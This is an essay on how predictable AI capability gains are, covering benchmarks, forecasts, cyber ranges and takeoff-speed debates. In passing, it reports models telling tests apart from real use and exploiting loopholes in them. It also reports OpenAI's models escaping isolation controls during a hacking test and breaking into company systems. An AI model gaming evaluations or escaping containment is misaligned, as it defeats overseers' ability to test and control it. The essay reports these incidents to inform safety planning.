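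Gains like this can arrive quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, released R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained base. On Epoch AI's public index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. The highest score among non-reasoning models had been rising by about six points a year, so the difference was equal to roughly a year of progress at that pace. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score overall has risen by about 14 points a year.

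A given fall in loss does not bring a fixed gain in ability, and loss can also improve faster than abilities do. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but 机器之心 reports that METR found the rise in capabilities index scores has not sped up as much.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would not show up in loss. The study covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with weights that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as it rose for the best downloadable models overall. The plausible range for that fraction is about a third to three quarters, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

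A model's loss and release date together accounted for about 90% of the differences in score in that sample. The gains that loss did not explain were therefore fairly regular, and someone who had tested finished models all along might have predicted most of them. They are a bigger problem for anyone who judges a model by the size of its training run or its loss alone.

### Better ways to use an existing model

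People can learn to get more out of a model without changing its weights. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as supplying knowledge, later training as giving the model access to it, and the "harness" as letting the model apply it. A harness is the software around a model, which might let it run code, search files or check its own work. Outsiders can often build a new harness without the developer's help.

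Adding a few words to a prompt can reveal an ability that a model already had but nobody had noticed. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima, Shixiang Shane Gu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to a version of GPT-3. Its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

It is hard for a test to establish what a model can't do, because performance depends on the model's prompts, its tools and how much computation it uses while answering. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate predictions for agents with a basic set-up and for agents with carefully optimised prompts and tools. Bengio and colleagues report that letting models use more computation on intermediate steps has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.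 A tester with little computation may therefore miss an ability that a customer with much more will find.

### Abilities nobody tested for

Unlike a chess program, a language model accepts any request that someone can put into words, so no list of tests can cover everything it might do. Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this by having their models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the models were not designed for. They used data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where a commercial program called COMPAS had produced risk scores. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

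COMPAS and the language model both predicted reoffending poorly, and both were biased. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.92 times as often as white defendants. For the language model, the ratio was 2.21 when the prompt included the defendant's race. The researchers chose this example partly because they thought nobody should use a language model for this purpose. As the models grew, they acquired a questionable ability that nobody had aimed for and that would have stayed unknown if nobody had tested for it.

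Restricting a product to one purpose doesn't necessarily restrict the model inside it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss anything. Even a well-chosen test may miss a dangerous ability before a model's release. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

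### Combinations of abilities

A team that tests a hundred separate skills has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to consider. Most of these combinations are uninteresting, but a model that can read technical manuals, write software and negotiate by email may be able to do something that testers would not predict from any one of those skills. Testers have no easy way to tell in advance which combinations matter.

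Researchers have observed something similar inside small models. In a neural network, a second layer can build on the results of the first. Kendiukhov describes the best-known example, a mechanism called an induction head. One component looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Another finds the token that followed it and predicts that the same token will come next. For example, if a document has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", the model can predict "Lovelace" when "Ada" appears again, even if the name was not in its training data.

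Neither component can do this alone, so the ability arrives when the two start working together. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that every one with more than one layer changed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Their measure of how much a model gained from earlier text rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Because this measure is based on loss, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump. But the jump happened early in training and in a very basic skill, so it is weak evidence that planning or deception would appear in the same way.

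### AI that speeds up AI research

Most forecasters assume that research will continue at roughly its past pace. This is less likely to hold if AI systems do a growing share of the research, because each improvement may help produce the next. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, follow current trends, or accelerate dramatically in this way. Pachocki thinks a new burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, and Lorica notes that AI is expected to contribute to it.

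The error in a forecast can grow quickly even without a sudden breakthrough. Suppose a government expects the capabilities index to keep rising by 14 points a year and plans for a gain of 21 points over eighteen months. If the pace doubles after six months, as METR estimates it roughly has at Anthropic, the gain will be 35 points, a level the government did not expect for another year.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems. They also describe how unused potential, called a capability overhang, could build up if companies kept discovering better training methods but held off using them. A company that started using them all at once, or a rival that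 stole them, could then make several years' worth of planned improvements in a much shorter time. Nobody has yet seen a large overhang put to use, so any estimate of how much shorter is a guess.

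## How often AI has jumped and how well people forecast it

The case for treating unpredictability as a hazard depends on important capabilities arriving unexpectedly. If AI rarely jumped, and forecasters saw most of its gains coming, the rest of the argument would apply to few real cases. AI's record is short, so this section starts with the longer record of technology in general.

### How often other technologies have jumped

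AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, by collecting inventions that people suspected of causing sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and then choosing metrics with usable historical data. This produced 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twelve of the trends contained at least one jump that was both robust and worth more than a century of earlier progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes these jumps to ten events.

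One of the jumps came in 1858, when the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic put the speed of messages about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. But several celebrated inventions caused no jump of even ten years. Penicillin caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, caused none in error rates, although researchers had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

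The average trend AI Impacts studied had 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. But some of the histories were short and may have left out jumps.

AI Impacts sees no convincing reason to expect a much higher rate of large jumps in AI. Some argue that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will make enormous progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things before, and large jumps have stayed rare. It considers the question open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

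This is somewhat reassuring about enormous jumps, but the survey counted only those worth ten years or more of progress, which is a very high bar in a fast-moving field. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would be 140 points. That is nearly six times the gap between GPT-4 (about 126) and GPT-5 (150). A much smaller jump would cause trouble for the tribunal. A jump of six months or a year could disrupt an institution that sets its budget annually, and the survey provides no base rate for jumps that small.

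### Smooth progress in ordinary work

The broadest evidence for smooth progress comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of ordinary jobs. It contrasts two ways AI could take over tasks. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from nearly always failing at some group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they get somewhat better at everything at once.

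Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 41 language models on examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the work. An answer passed if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits, and 60% of answers passed. When a task took people ten times as long, the pass rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower.

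Success falls much faster with task length on METR's software tasks than in the MIT study. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The table compares a curve drawn through those two points with the curve from the MIT study.

| Time the task takes people | All models on MIT's work tasks | GPT-5 on METR's software tasks |
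|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 86% |
| 2.5 hours | 61% | 48% |
| 25 hours | 54% | 12% |

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Mertens and colleagues show that the slope can reflect how many of a task's steps depend on one another. One wrong step may make a program fail its tests, while a manager may accept a report with one clumsy paragraph. A reader can also miss an error that running a program would expose.

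The studies also measured task length differently. METR timed professionals on most of its tasks, whereas the MIT study relied on workers' own reports of how long the work takes, and errors in those reports would flatten the curve. The slope stayed shallow when the MIT researchers allowed for differences between their 41 models, so pooling models of very different quality does not seem to explain it.

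The same progress can look slow or explosive depending on how it is measured. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' pass rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. Over the same period, the length of task that models could do at a fixed pass rate doubled every 2.7 months, a more than fortyfold increase. The two measures differ this much because pass rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the pass rate is equivalent to a huge increase in task length.

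The MIT data are good evidence that AI did not suddenly master whole occupations during those fifteen months. But they cover only tasks that involve a substantial amount of text and that GPT-4 had estimated a language model would shorten by at least 10%. They also end before late 2025, when AI agents took over much of programmers' work. And an average over thousands of tasks can rise smoothly while AI quickly becomes good enough at particular ones. For example, legal work had the lowest pass rate of any job family, at 49.8%. If that rate rose by ten points a year, the appeals that models write could still go from slightly too weak to good enough within a few months.

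### What METR's tasks can and cannot show

The time horizon has become harder to interpret as models have improved. METR's standard method assumes that making a task ten times as long always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This fits Lewis's suspicion that the mix of tasks METR uses exaggerates the speed-up around 2024.

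Other problems make METR's chart a less reliable guide to what a particular model can do than to the pace of progress over several years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if those estimates were systematically too long or too short by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

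METR tried to catch up in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

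Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a new line of research is promising. Sudden gains are therefore more likely on tasks with checkable answers, and forecasters who watch only one kind of task could be badly wrong about the other.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

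The clearest recent jump on a capabilities index came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, estimates from the company's graph that Opus 4.6, released in early February, scored about 153 on Anthropic's internal index and Mythos Preview scored about 161. The index had been rising by 15.7 points a year, so the eight-point gain equalled about six months of progress at the earlier rate, but it took two months. By AI Impacts' formula, which subtracts the time that passed, this was a discontinuity of about four months.

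Anthropic described the change as a bend in the trend, and the size of the bend depends heavily on where it starts. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) if the break is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (4.28 times) if it is at Opus 4.6. The larger estimate covers only two months, so a small error in either model's score would change it a lot. It also implies a gain of about 11 points, more than the graph seems to show.

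Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Leaks suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, the jump may have come largely from building a bigger model, and would not recur every two months. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue.

It was also unclear how much the eight points meant in practice. The same analysis assumed that time horizons would keep pace with the index, as they had for earlier models. On that assumption, 2.86 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours give Mythos Preview a horizon of 87 hours, more than two working weeks. METR could establish only that the horizon was "at least 16 hours", or two working days, because it had too few longer tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the model completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40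 hours. That suggests a horizon well above 16 hours, but three tasks are far too few to confirm 87 hours.

Even people who followed the subject closely missed the jump. The analyst had recently published an article about the future pace of AI, and wrote that it had "completely failed to anticipate this".

### The cyber test that was supposed to last

Cybersecurity offers another case, with less dispute over units. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 out of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, so an average gain of six steps was enough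 to take complete attacks from none to three in ten.

A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 attempts, and AISI reports that it also solved a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 out of 10. AISI needed harder tests, so it spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted weakness for models to find, and its design followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network.

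GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

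The test was easier than a real attack because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't reflect what the public versions will do. These are good reasons to doubt that an ordinary customer could repeat the attack for $168, but weaker reasons to doubt that the Astra models were much better at hacking than Sol.

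A test that one model always fails and another always passes is a poor measure of how much better the second model is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two Astra models, and includes results from more finely graded tests.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
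| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are large gains for one generation of models, but they are much less dramatic than the change from never succeeding to always succeeding. The Zero Energy result probably reflects both a real jump in skill and a threshold crossing. Sol's failures gave AISI's staff little idea of how close the next model would come. Now that two models have solved every completed run, the range can distinguish them from stronger models only by speed and cost.

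### Forecasts that were too low

De Zoete gave no probability, so we cannot calculate how surprised AISI was. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave probabilities in a forecast published on 14 January 2026. The forecast was of the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up. The forecast gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

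The forecast was out of date in less than two months. METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, and in at least some attempts the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally because the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

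Under the original forecast, a result above 40 hours would carry 2.3 bits of surprise, about as much as a coin landing heads twice in a row. One miss of that size is weak evidence that the forecasting method is flawed. But the word "again" in Cotra's title implies an earlier miss, which is more worrying because repeated misses in the same direction suggest that the method is too cautious.

Cotra also pointed out that long projects may be less demanding than their length suggests. People usually divide a year of software work into smaller jobs, connected by plans and notes. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour jobs and divide up the work themselves, they might be able to make progress on software projects of almost any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because everyone on a project benefits from understanding the whole. But it might work for many projects, and then a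 modest gain in time horizon would suddenly let agents do projects that take people years.

AISI also underestimated progress in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then surpassed the newer projection.

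Expert panels offer a better test than individual forecasts, because people who have been surprised are more likely to write about it than people who have not. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, to predict four measures of AI progress. It compared their forecasts with the results in 2025. In July of that year, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% (5.4 bits of surprise), and the experts 8.6% (3.5 bits). Both groups also underestimated progress on the other three measures, which were benchmarks. However, all four measures depend on how fast language models improve in general, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

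In the same institute's 2025 work on biological risk, most of the experts it consulted thought that AI wouldn't match a team of top virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work until about 2030 or later. When researchers ran the test, a model that was already available did about as well as the virologists. The result was a surprise because the experts had underestimated existing AI, not because its abilities jumped when it was tested. More caution about future models wouldn't have corrected that error.

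### Forecasts that were too high

Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. At the start of 2025, it was reasonable to argue that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in programming. Ryan Greenblatt writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August was a real possibility. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days in 2024, but without a very large jump.

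*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about superhuman AI arriving rapidly, also predicted faster progress than occurred. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that it had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, the programming benchmark, by the end of that month, but the best score was 75%. Another commenter argued that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating growth curve, which projected a horizon of four hours by the end of the year.

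People who sharply revised their forecasts after these misses would soon have been surprised in the other direction. Opus 4.6 passed the eight-hour mark in February 2026, about six months after the date Greenblatt had considered plausible. The fast scenario was wrong about August 2025, but it would have been a better guide for a government planning its workforce for 2030 than a straight extension of the old trend.

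In these examples, forecasters made errors in both directions. Most of the clear underestimates concern mathematics, programming and cybersecurity, where computers can check success, but several of the overestimates came from people who expected gains in those fields to arrive sooner than they did. Forecasters have often predicted the direction of progress correctly but misjudged the date by half a year or more, and in some cases by several years.

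### The proofs of autumn 2026

Pure mathematics was particularly hard to forecast. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that computers need exponential time to solve 3-SAT, a basic kind of logic puzzle. *The New York Times* covered the refutation in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Computers have checked both results line by line.

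The closest thing to a dated forecast of the second result comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025. The institute asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The typical expert gave it about a 60% chance by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 6% a year, so a solution in the first year would carry about four bits of surprise. The experts presumably expected AI to get better at mathematics over time, so they probably thought an early solution even less likely.

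The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have been harder still to predict. A forecaster would have had to foresee both that AI would become able to settle the question and that the answer would contradict what many researchers assumed. Researchers had shown that many other problems were hard if the hypothesis was true, and those results no longer give a reason to think the problems are hard.

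After the 2025 olympiad results, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that AI would soon prove something important, as it did that autumn. But that prediction would hardly have helped anyone whose work depended on one particular conjecture. There is also little public warning in mathematics, because an incomplete proof does not establish the result. A system could get steadily closer to solving a famous problem for months without producing anything outsiders would notice.

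### A jump or a change of speed?

A model that performs above the trend may be a one-off or the first sign that progress has become permanently faster, and these possibilities call for different plans. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This is close to the lower of the two figures that Anthropic had calculated after Mythos Preview, 1.86 and 4.28.

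The table shows how far each kind of change would put models ahead of the old trend of 15.7 points a year on Anthropic's index. It assumes that the 1.9-fold speed-up applies to the index, which METR did not claim.

| Time since the change | One jump of 8 points in two months, then the old pace | Lasting growth at 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5 points ahead | 2 points ahead |
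| 6 months | 5 | 7 |
| 1 year | 5 | 14 |
| 2 years | 5 | 28 |

The one-off jump looks more alarming at first, but the lasting change overtakes it within five months. After two years, the lasting change has put models 28 points ahead of the earlier trend, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index. A forecaster who mistakes a one-off jump for a new trend will soon expect far too much. Anyone who projected the 4.28-fold rate through the rest of 2026 would have made this mistake. But dismissing a lasting change as a one-off leads to errors that keep growing.

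In other technologies, a sudden jump has sometimes been followed by faster progress. In 1987, a new family of superconductors raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. AI Impacts also found that the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. The printing press seems to have sped up progress as well, cutting the doubling time of book production from 104 years to 43. In both cases, people at the time could not have known from the first data point how long the faster pace would last.

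AI progress has probably accelerated at least once. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began growing about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers began to emphasise reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the evidence comes mainly from a few areas. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and none on a fourth that gave models no access to external tools. The fourth had only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration there might have been too small to detect.

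The cause of a speed-up helps show whether it will last. A single clever idea gives a one-time gain, but help from AI should grow as the models improve, unless computing power or something else holds the research back. In April 2026, Anthropic said that the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research. Staff who answered an informal poll estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled overall progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By November, METR thought that most of the speed-up at Anthropic probably came from AI helping with the research.

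Outsiders can't yet check which of these is happening. METR's researchers saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Everyone else has to infer the pace from finished models, and two models announced nine days apart in April 2026 were evidence for different answers.

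## Why a sudden gain can do more damage than a gradual one

AI forecasters have often been wrong by half a year or more. These errors matter only if an unexpected gain in capability does more harm than the same gain would have done slowly or with notice. The tribunal might eventually get its thirty thousand extra appeals whether models learned to write them in one spring or over eight years. The argument that the faster change would be worse is about defences, meaning anything that lets people live safely with a capability, such as extra judges, repaired software or a new law.

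### Why defences lag behind

Defences take time to build, even when everyone wants them. AISI's Zero Energy took five months, and it is only a test, not a defence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, in the summer of 2026, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of research jobs were still on hold weeks later, waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI had money, expert staff and strong reasons to hurry, whereas a tribunal that needed more judges would have to persuade a ministry to pay for them before it could recruit and train them.

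People also rarely prepare for a danger until they see signs of it. A minister who wants more judges to handle a surge of AI-generated appeals, which no model can yet cause, will probably lose the money to a colleague whose hospitals are full today. If a capability arrives suddenly, the danger may not look real enough to get funding until the capability is already in use.

Mistakes with weak systems can teach people how to handle strong ones. Suppose early models write clumsy legal appeals that cite invented cases. Tribunal clerks learn to check every citation, and they keep the habit when the appeals become persuasive. Developers learn similarly, by turning one model's failures into tests for the next. A sudden jump skips the weak versions, so nobody gets this practice.

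If these arguments are right, gradual progress gives people earlier warning, more time to prepare and more chances to learn. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow transition to advanced AI so much better than a fast one that they suggested the opacity of AI that imitates the brain might be worth having. Being hard to understand is normally a drawback, but it may also make it harder for the AI to redesign itself, which would slow the transition.

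### A worked example

The adaptation gap is the amount of available capability that has no defences yet. The numbers here are illustrative. Defenders start work when they learn of a capability, and they catch up by one unit of capability every quarter. Damage is the size of the gap multiplied by the number of months it lasts, so a gap of two units that lasts three months does six unit-months of damage.

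| How capability arrives | Gap in each quarter | Damage in unit-months |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen jump of four units | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 30 |
| Four unforeseen steps of one unit, a quarter apart | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| Jump of four units with six months' warning | 2, 1 | 9 |
| Two units every quarter, without end | 2, 3, 4, 5, … | 42 after a year, and rising |

The jump does two and a half times as much damage as the four steps, although both end with the same capability. If the jump came nine months later, at the same time as the last of the four steps, the damage would still be 30, because nobody would have spent those nine months preparing. The difference therefore doesn't come from the capability arriving sooner.

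Large jumps are disproportionately expensive, because they open a wider gap that also takes longer to close. For an unforeseen jump of *J* units:

damage = 3 × (*J* + (*J* − 1) + … + 1) = 1.5 × *J* × (*J* + 1)

A jump of eight units therefore costs 108 unit-months, more than three times as much as a jump of four.

The amount of warning can matter more than the size of the jump. The damage from the four-unit jump is 18 with three months' notice, 9 with six months' notice, and zero with a year's notice, because the defences are then ready when it arrives. In this example, a large jump that everyone has known about for a year is therefore less harmful than four small surprises.

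Steady progress of two units a quarter would hardly surprise anyone after a few quarters. Yet early in the fourth quarter its damage passes that of the unforeseen jump, and the damage keeps growing because the defenders fall another unit behind each quarter. A six-month head start would keep the gap closed for only one quarter. If the defenders could also manage two units a quarter, the gap would never grow, and a one-quarter head start would remove it. The damage here depends mainly on how fast capability grows compared with defences, and a forecast helps little if the defenders can't go any faster.

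The example depends on several simplifications. Capability and defence have no common scale, as Lewis's objection to capability indexes implies, so only the comparisons are meaningful. Damage may also not be proportional to the gap. If ordinary safety margins could absorb a gap of one unit, the four steps would do no damage, but the damage from the jump would still be 18. On the other hand, a shock might make people work faster, as some who worry more about gradual change believe. If defenders worked twice as fast while the gap was wider than two units, the damage from the jump would be 21, still worse than the steps but by less.

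### The debate over takeoff speeds

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for preferring a slow takeoff in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

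Slow takeoff would still be very fast by today's standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while one that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to last only a few years, and thought people could easily fail to use them well. But it would be obvious that AI was transforming the world well before it could destroy anyone. Researchers would have some time to try different approaches to safety, and policy-makers some time to understand what was happening and respond.

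Christiano also thought a slow takeoff was more likely. He argued that it is usually easier to build a worse version of something than a better one, so somebody will probably build a worse version of any world-changing AI first, and it will change the world nearly as much. Because weaker systems already matter, a slow takeoff in this sense brings large effects sooner, so people who prefer it are not necessarily asking for AI development to be delayed.

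Christiano thinks the best counterexample is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are only about three times as large, but chimpanzees have no science and hardly any technology. If AI progress were like that, a system slightly worse than the decisive one might be nearly useless, so the world would get little warning. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

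Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay at length in September 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that weak systems would transform the economy first, partly because regulation would hold them back. He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change can make an enormous difference. If each improvement leads on average to 0.99 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.01 it keeps growing. Christiano accepted that nuclear weapons were a real jump, but said that physicists had specific reasons to expect one, and found no equally good reasons in AI. In fields where many people spend a lot of money, most progress is gradual, and a new method usually attracts attention before it overtakes the old one.

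Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. In the discussion that followed, Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected at 10–20%. A government that accepted Christiano's figures would still have to prepare for a fast takeoff.

Events have not settled the question. The world economy has not doubled in four years, let alone in one, so a takeoff by Christiano's measure hasn't begun. AI agents have transformed programming without a large jump in time horizons, which fits Christiano's view that weaker systems would matter first. But other occupations have changed far less, and a critic can reasonably say the debate was about much stronger systems than today's.

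Even if Christiano is right that AI will progress without sudden jumps, it may still progress too fast for most institutions. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them. Clearly superhuman systems follow within another year. If the rise were even, a government that began setting up a retraining programme at the 20% mark and needed two years to do it would open the programme when AI could already do nearly three quarters of jobs. This is close to the last row of the table, in which the defenders lose even though progress is gradual.

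### The case for releasing models in steps

Some developers argue that they can make the transition more gradual by releasing each model as they build it. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that people and institutions need experience of weaker systems to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and write regulation. It also argues that experts' predictions about AI have mostly been wrong, so nobody can plan for everything in advance. OpenAI wanted fewer situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right".

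The worked example shows why regular releases could help. Suppose a company builds a model one unit better than the last every quarter, but keeps all of them secret for a year. When it releases the fourth, the public gets a four-unit jump, although progress inside the company was smooth. If the company had released each model when it was ready, the total would have been 12 unit-months instead of 30. Regular releases can prevent a series of small hidden gains from reaching the public as one large surprise, though they can't make the research itself smoother.

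OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes this caution to its earlier belief that powerful AI would arrive in one discontinuous moment. If that were true, developers could practise for the moment only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. People who expected a jump tended to see ChatGPT's release as harmful to safety, while those who expected continuous progress tended to see it as a chance to learn.

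The policy also suits a company that earns money by releasing models. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that its new account favoured releasing a model unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. That would be a bad rule for capabilities that arrive unexpectedly, since the evidence might not exist until after the release.

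Another criticism is that OpenAI never makes clear what it means by "continuous". *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, makes this complaint. It is fair, because continuous progress can be very fast. OpenAI had written that even a transition that started slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. Steps help only if they are small compared with what defenders can do between them, and the single generation from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was enough to defeat AISI's hardest network.

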